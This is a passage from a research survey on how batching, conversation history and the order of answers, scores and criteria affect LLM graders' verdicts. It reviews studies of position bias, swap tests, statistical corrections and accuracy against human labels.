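Search systems often ask a model to judge a batch of documents against one query. In this task, unlike in grading exam answers, the other documents in the batch can be legitimate evidence. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, give the example of a query about sea otters' role in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp may look irrelevant until another passage explains that otters eat urchins. Some verdicts that change with the batch may therefore be reasonable responses to new information.

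Huang and colleagues separated the effect of random sampling from the effects of context. For each query in a benchmark of difficult searches, they took one relevant document and had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model judge it thirty times in batches of ten. The variance of the verdict was 0.062 when the batch stayed exactly the same, 0.103 when only the order changed, and 0.113 when the other documents changed too.

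The chance that two judgments of the same document disagree is twice the variance, so they disagreed about 12%, 21% and 23% of the time in the three conditions. Order contributed 36% of the total variance, the choice of neighbors about 9%, and random sampling the remaining 55%. Huang and colleagues describe this split as a heuristic because the sources of variance are not fully independent. The share of relevant documents that the model recognized stayed at 27–28% in all three conditions. As in Xie and Alanwar's experiment, which used a different model and task, order mattered more than the choice of neighbors, and the average did not show the changes in individual judgments.

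*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) measured how shuffling candidate documents affects which ones are kept. Models scored 100 candidates per query in batches of 20, and a cut-off decided which to keep. Shuffling the candidates before splitting them into batches changed both their order and which documents were scored together. Five versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained differently for the task, differed in ranking quality by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overlap between the sets of documents kept under two different orders ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. At 0.66, about a third of the documents kept under at least one of the two orders were missing under the other.

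Frohmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, which they treat as a frontier model. It ranked documents better than any of the five trained versions, but the sets of documents it kept overlapped by only 0.707. In a question-answering task, it scored ten passages in one prompt, and a separate model answered from the five it scored highest. Changing the order of the passages changed the answer 9.4% of the time.

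GPT-5.4 also scored sets of chatbot responses, from which the system picked one as "chosen" and one as "rejected" for training another model. Reordering the responses changed the selected pair 49% of the time. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's comparisons were ties, and these figures assume that ties are broken without regard to prompt order. If the system kept tied candidates in prompt order, the rates rose to 20% for the answers and 85% for the pairs. GPT-5.4 does not let users set the temperature, so randomness may account for some of the changes. Still, this is the most direct evidence that even a much stronger model's score for an item depends on what surrounds it in a shared prompt.

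Frohmann and colleagues could reduce the problem by training. Their method shows the model the same batch in two random orders and minimizes

$$\operatorname{mean}_d\,(s_1(d)-y(d))^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\operatorname{mean}_d\,(s_i(d)-\bar s(d))^2,$$

where $s_i(d)$ is the score of document $d$ in order $i$, $\bar s(d)$ is the average of its two scores, $y(d)$ is a target score from a teacher model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the scores accurate, and the second penalizes disagreement between the orders. Without the first term, the model could satisfy the second by giving every document the same score.

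Training with the penalty raised the overlap of the kept sets to 0.835, from 0.656 with ordinary training on a single order. Averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders reached only 0.707 and took ten times as much computation to run. The penalty helped less when selecting chatbot responses, where the selected pair still changed 66% of the time, down from 87%. Training can therefore make a batched scorer more stable without making it separable.

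### Whether good neighbors help or hurt

Flip rates show that neighboring items affect a verdict, but not whether a strong neighbor raises or lowers it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested the direction with documents that human assessors had graded for relevance from 0 to 3. They took four or eight documents of grade 2 and placed either very relevant documents (grade 3) or irrelevant ones (grade 0) before them. The model scored the whole batch in one call.

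GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave the same grade-2 documents lower scores after very relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. With four documents in each part of the batch, GPT-4 did so on nine of the ten search topics. Earlier research had found this contrast effect in human assessors and called it threshold priming. The larger Llama 2 model showed the effect only in the shortest batches. In the longest batches, it scored documents slightly higher after very relevant ones, though this result was barely significant. All four models are old, so the study is better evidence that the contrast effect can happen than that it happens in current graders.

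Hida and colleagues' results partly fit a contrast effect. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the papers were relevant, batching raised the share of papers that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. A borderline abstract may look better among nineteen mostly irrelevant ones. In the one review where about half the papers were relevant, batching lowered the share by 25 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward including a middling share of every batch. One balanced review is not enough to decide between this explanation and contrast.

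### Grading one item after another in a conversation

Some graders receive items one at a time but keep the earlier items and verdicts in the conversation. Unlike in item batching, the model cannot see later items, but earlier items and verdicts can still affect its next verdict. Researchers have tested the widest range of commercial models in this setting.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. In the skewed conversations, 90% of the earlier answers were the same. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model was uncertain. Five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test, both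 shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, the same as the average for all twelve. GPT-4.1 Nano, a much smaller model, shifted by 0.34.

Temkit describes the shift as a pull toward the earlier answers, the opposite of contrast. But the paper defines a positive bias score as a move toward the earlier answers and reports an average score of −0.054. The direction of the effect is therefore less clear than its size, which is also uncertain because Temkit's program could not read 7% of the responses. If all of these had gone against the effect, the average shift would fall from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025.

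Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tried the same arrangement on real coursework. Grok-4.1-Fast, a model from xAI, graded 50 graduate students' reports on research papers, either independently or with all earlier reports and grades still in the conversation. They ran each condition three times and averaged the grades. When the conversation took the reports in alphabetical order, the agreement between its grades and the independent ones was 0.374, on a scale where 1 means the grades differ at most by a constant. In reverse alphabetical order, the agreement was 0.511. When Grok graded all 180 reports in the course independently, the agreement between any two single runs was at least 0.67, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

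Zhou and colleagues also checked what share of the reports with low human grades were in the bottom fifth of Grok's ranking. Independent grading placed 42% of them there, compared with 33% and 25% for the two conversations. Few of the 50 reports had low human grades, so these percentages differ by only a few students. The experiment is stronger evidence that alphabetical order can affect a student's grade than that independent grading is more accurate.

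## Experiments that change the order of answers and criteria

The order of the two answers can also affect pairwise grading, even though it is not evidence about either answer. Swapping the answers and grading them again can therefore reveal errors without human labels.

### The swap test

Suppose a grader compares two summaries, X and Y, of the same article. The first call presents X and then Y, and the second presents Y and then X, with the same model, question and article. The tester has to work out which summary each reply refers to, since a grader that answers "the first one" both times has picked X once and Y once.

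If the grader can also declare a tie, the two orders can produce nine different pairs of verdicts, which fall into four groups. The percentages below come from Zarei and colleagues, who had GPT-5-mini compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with the article placed before the summaries.

| Verdict with X first, then with Y first | Outcome | Forced choice | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
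| X, X or Y, Y | The same summary wins twice | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| X, Y or Y, X | Reversal: the same slot wins twice | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| A winner in one order, a tie in the other | Partial disagreement | – | 26.4% |
| Tie, tie | Stable tie | – | 12.6% |

Allowing ties halved the reversals, but total disagreement, which includes pairs with a tie in only one order, rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. A paper could therefore report that the tie option made this grader more or less consistent, depending on whether it counted those pairs as disagreements. Across four graders and two prompt layouts, the option reduced reversals in seven of the eight combinations and increased total disagreement in six.

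The option to declare a tie can change which summaries a grader chooses, even if the grader almost never uses it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie in only one of its 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the prompt offered that option.

Forced choice cannot reveal how often a grader finds two answers equal, as *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves. A grader that picks X in 60% of forced choices may prefer X 60% of the time and Y 40%. But the recorded choices would look the same if it preferred X 30% of the time and Y 20%, found no difference in the other half, and split those cases 60/40 in favor of X.

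A reversal can come from chance as well as from position bias. A grader that tossed a coin in every call would reverse on half of all pairs without favoring either slot. The direction of the reversals helps separate bias from chance. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice on 52.3% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1.0%, which is a strong preference for the first slot. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot twice on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot twice on 12.3%, so it reversed on almost a quarter of the pairs with hardly any overall preference.

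### How often verdicts reverse

Zarei and colleagues had four graders choose between pairs of summaries, and the graders reversed their choices on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. The summaries, which four models had written for 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, were unusually hard to tell apart. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the grader named a winner. Zarei and colleagues then held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, and the longer one's share fell to 57%. The length limit removed a misleading cue but left the grader with little other basis for choosing.

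Moving the article changed the reversal rates considerably, but no layout was best for every grader. GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27.1% of pairs when the article came first and 48.6% when it came last, while DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed on 53.2% with the article first and 32.7% with it last. The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were coherent. Among sets of three summaries for which a grader picked a consistent winner in every pair, at most 1.7% were circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

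*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality gap between answers strongly affects how consistent graders are when the order is reversed. The study used 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Thirteen graders compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The two verdicts on a pair counted as inconsistent unless both favored the same answer or both were ties.

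On easy pairs, inconsistency ranged from 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28% for Claude 3 Haiku. On hard pairs, it ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. A preliminary test on 1,120 pairs found a wider range, from 25% to 76% for Llama3-8B, but it covered only three small models. All these rates include some random variation because the graders ran at their default temperature.

Feng and colleagues also gave a sample of 50 questions to 20 graduate students. Verdicts differed between the two orders for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. A different student judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between students and do not measure human position bias.

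The clearest example of a grader favoring one position comes from video. In *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model judged which of two edits of the same footage better conveyed a given message. A professional editor made one edit and Gemini-3-pro made the other. The professional's edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Random variation would leave the two rates about equal, so the grader must have picked whichever edit came first on at least 35% of pairs. When the order stayed the same, repeated runs agreed on 83–87% of verdicts.

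The absolute win rates in *MEDit-Bench* are less trustworthy than this difference. In its main results, Gemini-3-pro won in both orders on 72.8% of pairs. That is impossible given these verdicts, in which its edits won only 44.4% of the time when shown second. The paper names more than one Gemini model as the grader, so the two figures may come from different graders.

### A replication that found almost no bias

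By contrast, Soumik (2026) called position bias negligible in all five models tested: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The paper, *Judging the Judges*, compares ways to reduce graders' biases and is separate from the medical study with the same main title. Soumik says the likely reason for the result is that instruction tuning has improved since the earlier studies.

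The test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The bias score was the share of pairs won by the first slot minus the share won by the second, and it never exceeded 0.04. This is good evidence that these graders do not automatically favor a slot when the answers are identical. But a grader can recognize identical texts and call a tie, which is much easier than comparing two different answers of similar quality. The score would also be zero if the two slots won equally often.

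Soumik's results on 400 pairs from MT-Bench show that order still mattered for real answers. One strategy graded each pair in both orders and recorded a tie unless the verdicts agreed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points over grading in one order, depending on the model. For each extra tie, one order produced a winner that the other did not confirm, although random variation may account for a few of these cases. Soumik calls this "position sensitivity" and distinguishes it from position bias.

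| Study | Material | Ties allowed | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of equal length | No | Reversals | 24–53% |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers from six models | Yes | Any change of verdict | 7–28% |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers from one model | Yes | Any change of verdict | 25–57% |
| Ogata and colleagues | Human and AI video edits | No | Difference in win rate between slots | 35 points |
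| Soumik | Identical answers | Yes | First-slot wins minus second-slot wins | At most 0.04 |
| Soumik | Chatbot answers | Yes | Extra ties after swapping | 8–17 points |

Feng and colleagues also tested the two Gemini 2.5 models and found that their verdicts changed on 7–9% of easy pairs and 25–27% of hard ones. Newer models therefore cannot fully explain Soumik's low scores. The difference comes mostly from what the studies measured and which pairs they used.

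A simple model shows how much a grader's reversal rate can depend on which pairs it is tested on. Let $g$ be the grader's preference for X over Y, in log-odds, and let $b$ be its preference for the first slot. The log-odds that X wins are then $g + b$ when X comes first and $g - b$ when it comes second. Suppose $b = 1$ and the verdicts in the two orders are independent. If the answers are equally good ($g = 0$), swapping the order changes the winner in 61% of pairs. If X is clearly better ($g = 3$), it does so in 13%. The bias is the same in both cases, so studies of close pairs and of lopsided pairs can report very different reversal rates for the same grader.

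But some of the disagreement is real. DeepSeek-V3.1 on summaries and the Gemini grader on video strongly favored one position, and Soumik's results give no reason to expect otherwise. A low position-bias score on identical chatbot answers is a weak reason to skip the swap test on another task.

### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

When a grader scores one answer at a time, there is no order of answers to change, but the order of the scores in the rubric can still vary. The grader picks from a list of scores with descriptions, much as in a multiple-choice test. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list matters for six open models.

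For a five-point scale, the experiment used ten orders: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five of 5-4-3-2-1. Every score then appears twice in every position, so an unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the answers are. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Rubrics usually list the lowest score first, so a preference for the last position would tend to raise marks.

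The order of criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores, as in criterion batching. Xu and colleagues rotated six criteria for stories and four for summaries while keeping each scale fixed. In 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's place in the list. The average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring places ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale across graders and materials. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. Correcting for the order of the scores on the scale does not reduce this effect.

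Differences of this size can change which answer wins. When a grader scored four candidate answers to the same prompt, averaging the scores over ten orders of the score list gave a different top answer than the usual order did on 15–41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores barely depended on position, the top answer changed on 21–38% of prompts. Ties may explain part of this, because a single order at temperature 0 gives whole-number scores, so several candidates can tie for first place until averaging separates them.

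Telling the grader to ignore the order barely reduced the bias, which stayed at 99% of its original strength. Asking it to reason step by step left it at 92%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Most graders showed the least bias on scales of three or five points and more on scales of two or nine.

### Averaging and declaring ties

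The simplest remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position in the estimated win rates, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the verdict changes with the order. It also leaves in place any error that the grader makes in both orders. In Soumik's tests, four of the five graders strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76 after averaging over both positions.

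In the video study, the grader's verdicts were still far from human opinion after averaging over both orders. The grader preferred the professional's edit 37.9% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 56.7% of the time. When the professional's edit came first, the grader preferred it 55.6% of the time, close to the human figure, but only because its preference for the first slot offset its preference for the AI edits. In that order, the grader and humans agreed on 59.9% of individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.18. The human evaluators always saw the professional's edit as Video A, so position bias may have affected their figure too.

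Rubrics have more than two possible orders, but averaging over a few gives most of the improvement. Xu and colleagues varied the order of scores and found that averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. The improvement was clear in eight of twelve combinations of grader and dataset, mostly for graders with a strong bias.

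Declaring a tie whenever the two orders disagree requires grading each pair twice, as averaging the two orders does. On MT-Bench, the tie rule raised agreement with human labels for all five of Soumik's graders, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. Human raters called 24% of those pairs ties, while four of the graders did so on only 3–4% when they saw a single order. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from producing more ties.

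On LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong and, random variation aside, the rule could not have raised accuracy. It suits only data in which real ties are common.

A better prompt can reduce the disagreements before the rule applies. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, again in both orders, ties fell from 33% to 12% of MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with human labels reached 69.5%, up from 58.0% with the basic prompt in one order.

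Zarei and colleagues combined the tie option with a step in which the grader first analyzed the summaries on each criterion. Compared with judging each criterion without either measure, this reduced total disagreement by 44–65% in all eight combinations of grader and layout. It also required extra calls and produced fewer decisions. Graders declared a tie in both orders in 51–67% of cases and consistently picked the same winner in only 9–29%. Most of the remaining disagreement concerned which summary was more informative, the criterion that depends most on content (a median of 42.7%, compared with 4.0% for fluency).

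### Statistical correction and training

Statistical correction estimates the slot preference and subtracts it. In the model above, half the sum of the two log-odds is $g$ and half their difference is $b$. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by giving each answer a score and each grader its own $b$. Averaging the two probabilities instead keeps the right winner but understates the margin, which distorts a ranking fitted to many such margins. If $g = 1$ and $b = 2$, X wins 95.3% of the time from the first slot and 26.9% from the second, an average of 61.1%, but it would win 73.1% without the slot preference.

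The bias can be corrected without showing the grader every pair in both orders. Suppose a grader sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The differences in quality cancel around this circle, so the three log-odds in favor of the first-placed answer add up to $3b$. Three comparisons can therefore identify the bias, whereas showing each pair in both orders would take six. If the grader gives only verdicts, estimating the log-odds requires repeating each comparison or having many such circles in the data.

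Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 graders on three benchmarks that include human preferences. To test the correction, they showed five order-sensitive graders 95% of comparisons in the same order. Rankings that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices, while the corrected rankings stayed stable.

The main assumption in *DIAL* is that each grader has a constant slot preference. Zarei and colleagues' results suggest that this holds only within a fixed prompt layout, since moving the article reversed the direction of the bias for some graders. The model in *DIAL* also doesn't allow for ties, which *BayesJudge* adds. Removing the slot preference leaves the grader's own preferences, which people may not share, so Cai and colleagues use a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the result. The method is better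 suited to ranking systems against each other than to deciding a single disputed pair.

Training could make a second call unnecessary, but there is little evidence that it does. Feng and colleagues compared six graders fine-tuned for evaluation with the models they started from. On hard pairs, five became more consistent, with 21–35% less inconsistency, while the sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, became 10% less consistent. M-Prometheus-7B improved the most, but its verdicts still changed on 53% of pairs. This training taught the models to evaluate answers in general and did not specifically penalize disagreement between orders. The penalty that Frohmann and colleagues used for batches of documents is more direct, but the scores still depended on order after training.

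## Tests of batched grading against human labels

Flip rates measure how many verdicts change with the format, but verdicts must be compared with correct labels to determine whether grading gets worse. In these comparisons, the results of batching have ranged from almost no loss of accuracy to verdicts little better than guessing. The results differ partly because of what the batches contain. In item batching, each item usually has its own short evidence, whereas in criterion batching all the questions concern the same evidence, which may be very long.

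### Item batching with tweets

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* tested item batching on 3,962 tweets about content moderation. Two trained research assistants had coded each tweet for its relevance, its topic, its stance on Section 230 (a US law that limits platforms' liability for users' posts), and whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution. Every disagreement between them was resolved to produce the labels. Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba answered one of these four questions at a time, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per call.

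Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 tweet to 100, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets per call, where the Google and Alibaba models lost 3–4. OpenAI's two small reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27–36 points in batches of 250 or more, and many of their replies were unreadable. GPT-5-nano had already begun to lose accuracy in batches of five.

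The effect of batch size differed across the four questions. At 1,000 tweets per call, most models lost 5–9 points on relevance, but several became more accurate on topic. The study suggests that the other tweets show a model how the topics are distributed, which helps it place the boundaries between categories. The evidence for this is thin because only 611 tweets had a topic label, so each topic result at the two largest batch sizes comes from one or two calls.

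The study concludes that batches of 25 to 100 tweets are safe for most current models, because batching adds less error than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6–21% depending on the question. But it used only one shuffled order of the tweets, so it could not measure how often a tweet's label would change if it were batched with different tweets. The prompts also included two worked examples per category, which may have helped the models apply a more consistent standard than they would have with instructions alone.

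### Item batching with search results

Batching can also improve grading. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro rate from 0 to 3 how well passages answered a search query. They used two public test collections and a private set of legal searches. The models rated each passage alone or in a batch, and either once or 15 times, with the 15 ratings averaged to give the final score.

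The table gives results for legal searches with 30 candidate passages. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages score above irrelevant ones. In the batched condition, the passages were randomly reshuffled and split into new batches of ten for each repetition.

| Model | Alone, one score | Alone, average of 15 | Batches of ten, one score | Batches of ten, average of 15 |
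|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 41% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 24% | 28% | 22% | 38% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 24% | 29% | 25% | 39% |

With one score per passage, neither batched grading nor grading passages alone was clearly better. With 15 scores per passage, a batched method that shuffled the passages did best for every model and dataset, by 1 to 20 points over grading alone. But for 30 passages, 15 rounds in batches of ten take 45 calls, compared with 30 calls to grade each passage once alone, and the model has to read every passage 15 times.

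One plausible reason neighboring passages might help is calibration. A model that sees only one passage has to decide what "some answer, but unclear" means with nothing to compare it to. Other passages give it examples of strong and weak answers to the same query, so it can use the scale more consistently. The tweet study gives a similar explanation for its gains on topic.

Korikov and colleagues propose a different reason, that changing the neighbors makes the repeated scores more varied, so averaging them adds more information. Suppose a model's underlying scores for two passages are 1.4 and 0.6, and it rounds to the nearest whole number. Graded alone, both passages get a 1 every time. If the neighbors shift each underlying score at random by up to half a point either way, the first passage gets a 2 in 40% of calls, and the second gets a 0 in 40%. Over many calls, their averages approach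 1.4 and 0.6, which puts the passages in the right order.

The results fit this second explanation better. When Claude Sonnet 3 rated the legal passages in the same batches of ten each time, 15 repetitions raised its result only from 22% to 27%, compared with 38% when the batches changed. However, the fixed batches also kept the passages in the same order, which preserves any position bias, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of varying a passage's neighbors.

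Larger batches removed the advantage over grading passages one at a time. In legal searches with 90 candidate passages, GPT-4o scored 36% with reshuffled batches of 30. With all 90 in one call it scored 29%, the same as when it graded each passage alone. Near the end of the 90-passage batches, the models barely distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

The gains may not carry over to exam answers or social-media comments, because passages for the same query can help explain one another, as in the earlier example about sea otters and kelp.

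### Criterion batching on reports and coding trajectories

Each case in Peng and colleagues' RuVerBench pairs a research report or a coding agent's trajectory with one criterion and a human label. When given one criterion per call, the best models came close to the human annotators' accuracy. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%.

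Peng and colleagues then tested criterion batching with six other models on a fixed 20% subset of the cases. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, for four of the six models when they graded criteria in batches instead of one per call.

| Model | Reports, 2 criteria | Reports, 4 criteria | Coding, 2 criteria | Coding, 4 criteria | Coding, 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
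| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

On research reports, the changes in accuracy were small and mixed. The largest loss was 6.5 points, with three criteria per call, while Qwen3.5-27B gained slightly at every batch size. On coding trajectories, which are about seven times as long on average, all six models lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more.

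Chance variation between runs cannot explain losses this large. When the models repeated the coding test with one criterion per call, their overall scores had standard deviations of only 0.25 to 1.08 points. But the exact losses are uncertain, because the subset has only about 170 coding cases. In the full benchmark, 83% of the coding criteria are met. If the subset has the same balance, it contains about 29 unmet criteria, divided among four categories that count equally. One more error on an unmet criterion would then lower the overall score by nearly 2 points.

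Two of the results also leave the size of the effect much less certain than its direction. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on the full coding benchmark with one criterion per call. If its score on the subset was similar, a loss of 35.4 points would put it below the 50% expected from guessing. Another result is that one of the six models gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call but lost 15.4 with four.

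It is also unclear what kind of error caused the losses. Peng and colleagues assigned random verdicts when a reply remained unreadable, so one badly formatted reply could randomize every verdict in its batch. Batching may also have made the graders too lenient, which lowers balanced accuracy much more than plain accuracy when most criteria are met.

### Length and the number of criteria

The tweet study included a test that separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of questions. Models answered 4, 10 or 25 questions about each tweet, with 25 tweets per call. Only four of the questions had human labels. The others, such as whether a tweet was sarcastic, were included to add work. With up to ten questions, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy with one question. With 25 questions, those seven lost 1.6–6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5.

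A control prompt contained only the four labeled questions, plus enough background text to match the length of the 25-question prompt. All eight models did about as well with it as with the ordinary four-question prompt. The loss therefore came from the extra questions, not the added length.

This is compatible with the large losses on coding trajectories. The models could ignore the background text, whereas a criterion about a coding agent's use of tools may require the grader to check every tool call in the trajectory. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the grader having to make several such decisions over the same long evidence. Length may matter mainly when the grader has to search the text again for each criterion.

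Models may also reason less about each criterion when they grade several at once. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent models grade 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion, either one criterion per call or a whole rubric at once. When grading whole rubrics, GPT-5.6 Luna generated about half as many reasoning tokens for the same criteria before answering, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash generated a third fewer. Less reasoning may matter little for a short essay, but it could cause a model to miss evidence scattered through a long trajectory.

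Rao and Callison-Burch's main method graded one criterion per call because of the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion influences the scores on others. Their main conclusions were the same when they graded the whole rubric in one call. But those conclusions are about how language models compare with cheaper classifiers, and they could hold even if batching made the language models somewhat less accurate, so the matching results are only weak evidence that criterion batching is harmless.

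### Criterion batching in training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the effect of using batched verdicts to train another model. Two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, with either one criterion or the whole rubric in each call. The reward for an answer was the weighted share of criteria it met. The study measured the graders' accuracy as agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models rather than with human labels.

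Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of grader, trained model and subject. It made the smaller grader pass more criteria, both correctly and wrongly. This increase was larger for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric than for those near the end, so the verdict on a criterion depended partly on its position. Batching affected the larger grader much less.

A permissive grader is a particular problem for GRPO, the training method in this study. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. When the smaller grader scored answers to science questions, batching raised the share of such groups from 4.7% to 25.3% for one trained model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other.

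The effect on the trained models was smaller than these figures might suggest. Zhang and colleagues call it a cost to downstream performance in one place and a limited downstream impact in another. They compared the two methods 16 times, and a stronger model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Grading one criterion per call led to the higher average score in ten comparisons, and batching did in six.

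Batching scored higher in six comparisons, but each time by less than the standard deviation between repeated runs. Grading one criterion per call scored higher in all seven comparisons where the gap was larger than either method's standard deviation. Five of those seven used the smaller grader. Averaged over all the comparisons, batching lowered the final score by about 0.012 with the smaller grader and 0.004 with the larger one.

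Batching thus made results worse in these experiments, though usually only slightly and mostly with the weaker grader. The 16 comparisons are not fully independent, because each trained model took two tests. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model served as both the grader and the model being trained, and each method did better on two of the four tests. The only scores reported for that experiment are the best reached during training, so they are weak evidence about small differences between the methods.

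### One overall score or many separate verdicts

Many rubrics ask for a single overall score rather than a verdict on each criterion. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared several ways to produce such a score. In the "single rubric" method, the grader received the whole rubric in one call and gave one score. In the "list of items" method, the grader checked each required element in a separate call and answered yes or no, and a program added up the results.

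The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better. BioTAQ has 48 written answers about biology techniques, each with between 1 and 22 required elements. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software interface.

| Model | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
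|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On BioTAQ, separate calls helped the three smaller models and hurt the two larger ones, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. On TwistDNA, separate calls increased the error for all five models.

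Dev and colleagues also broke a general rubric into a hierarchy of weighted subcriteria. This increased the error for every model on both student essays and attempts to get chatbots to produce harmful content. For GPT-4.1, the error on the chatbot attempts rose from 0.098 to 0.235. The weights came from synthetic examples, which may not have resembled the real ones.

The TwistDNA results do not necessarily contradict those of Peng and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things, even though the agents' records can also run to tens of thousands of tokens. Peng and colleagues checked every verdict on a criterion, while Dev and colleagues checked only the total. A total can be correct even if the grader wrongly passes one element and wrongly fails another, but the errors add up if the grader is slightly too strict on every element. The single rubric also let the grader weigh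 the work as a whole instead of answering a series of yes-or-no questions.

Dev and colleagues' recommendation to use a single rubric by default therefore applies to overall scores. It is not evidence that a grader can return twenty reliable verdicts in one call. The results on coding trajectories are more relevant when each verdict matters separately, such as when a monitor checks whether an agent broke a particular rule.

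### How accuracy and flip rates fit together

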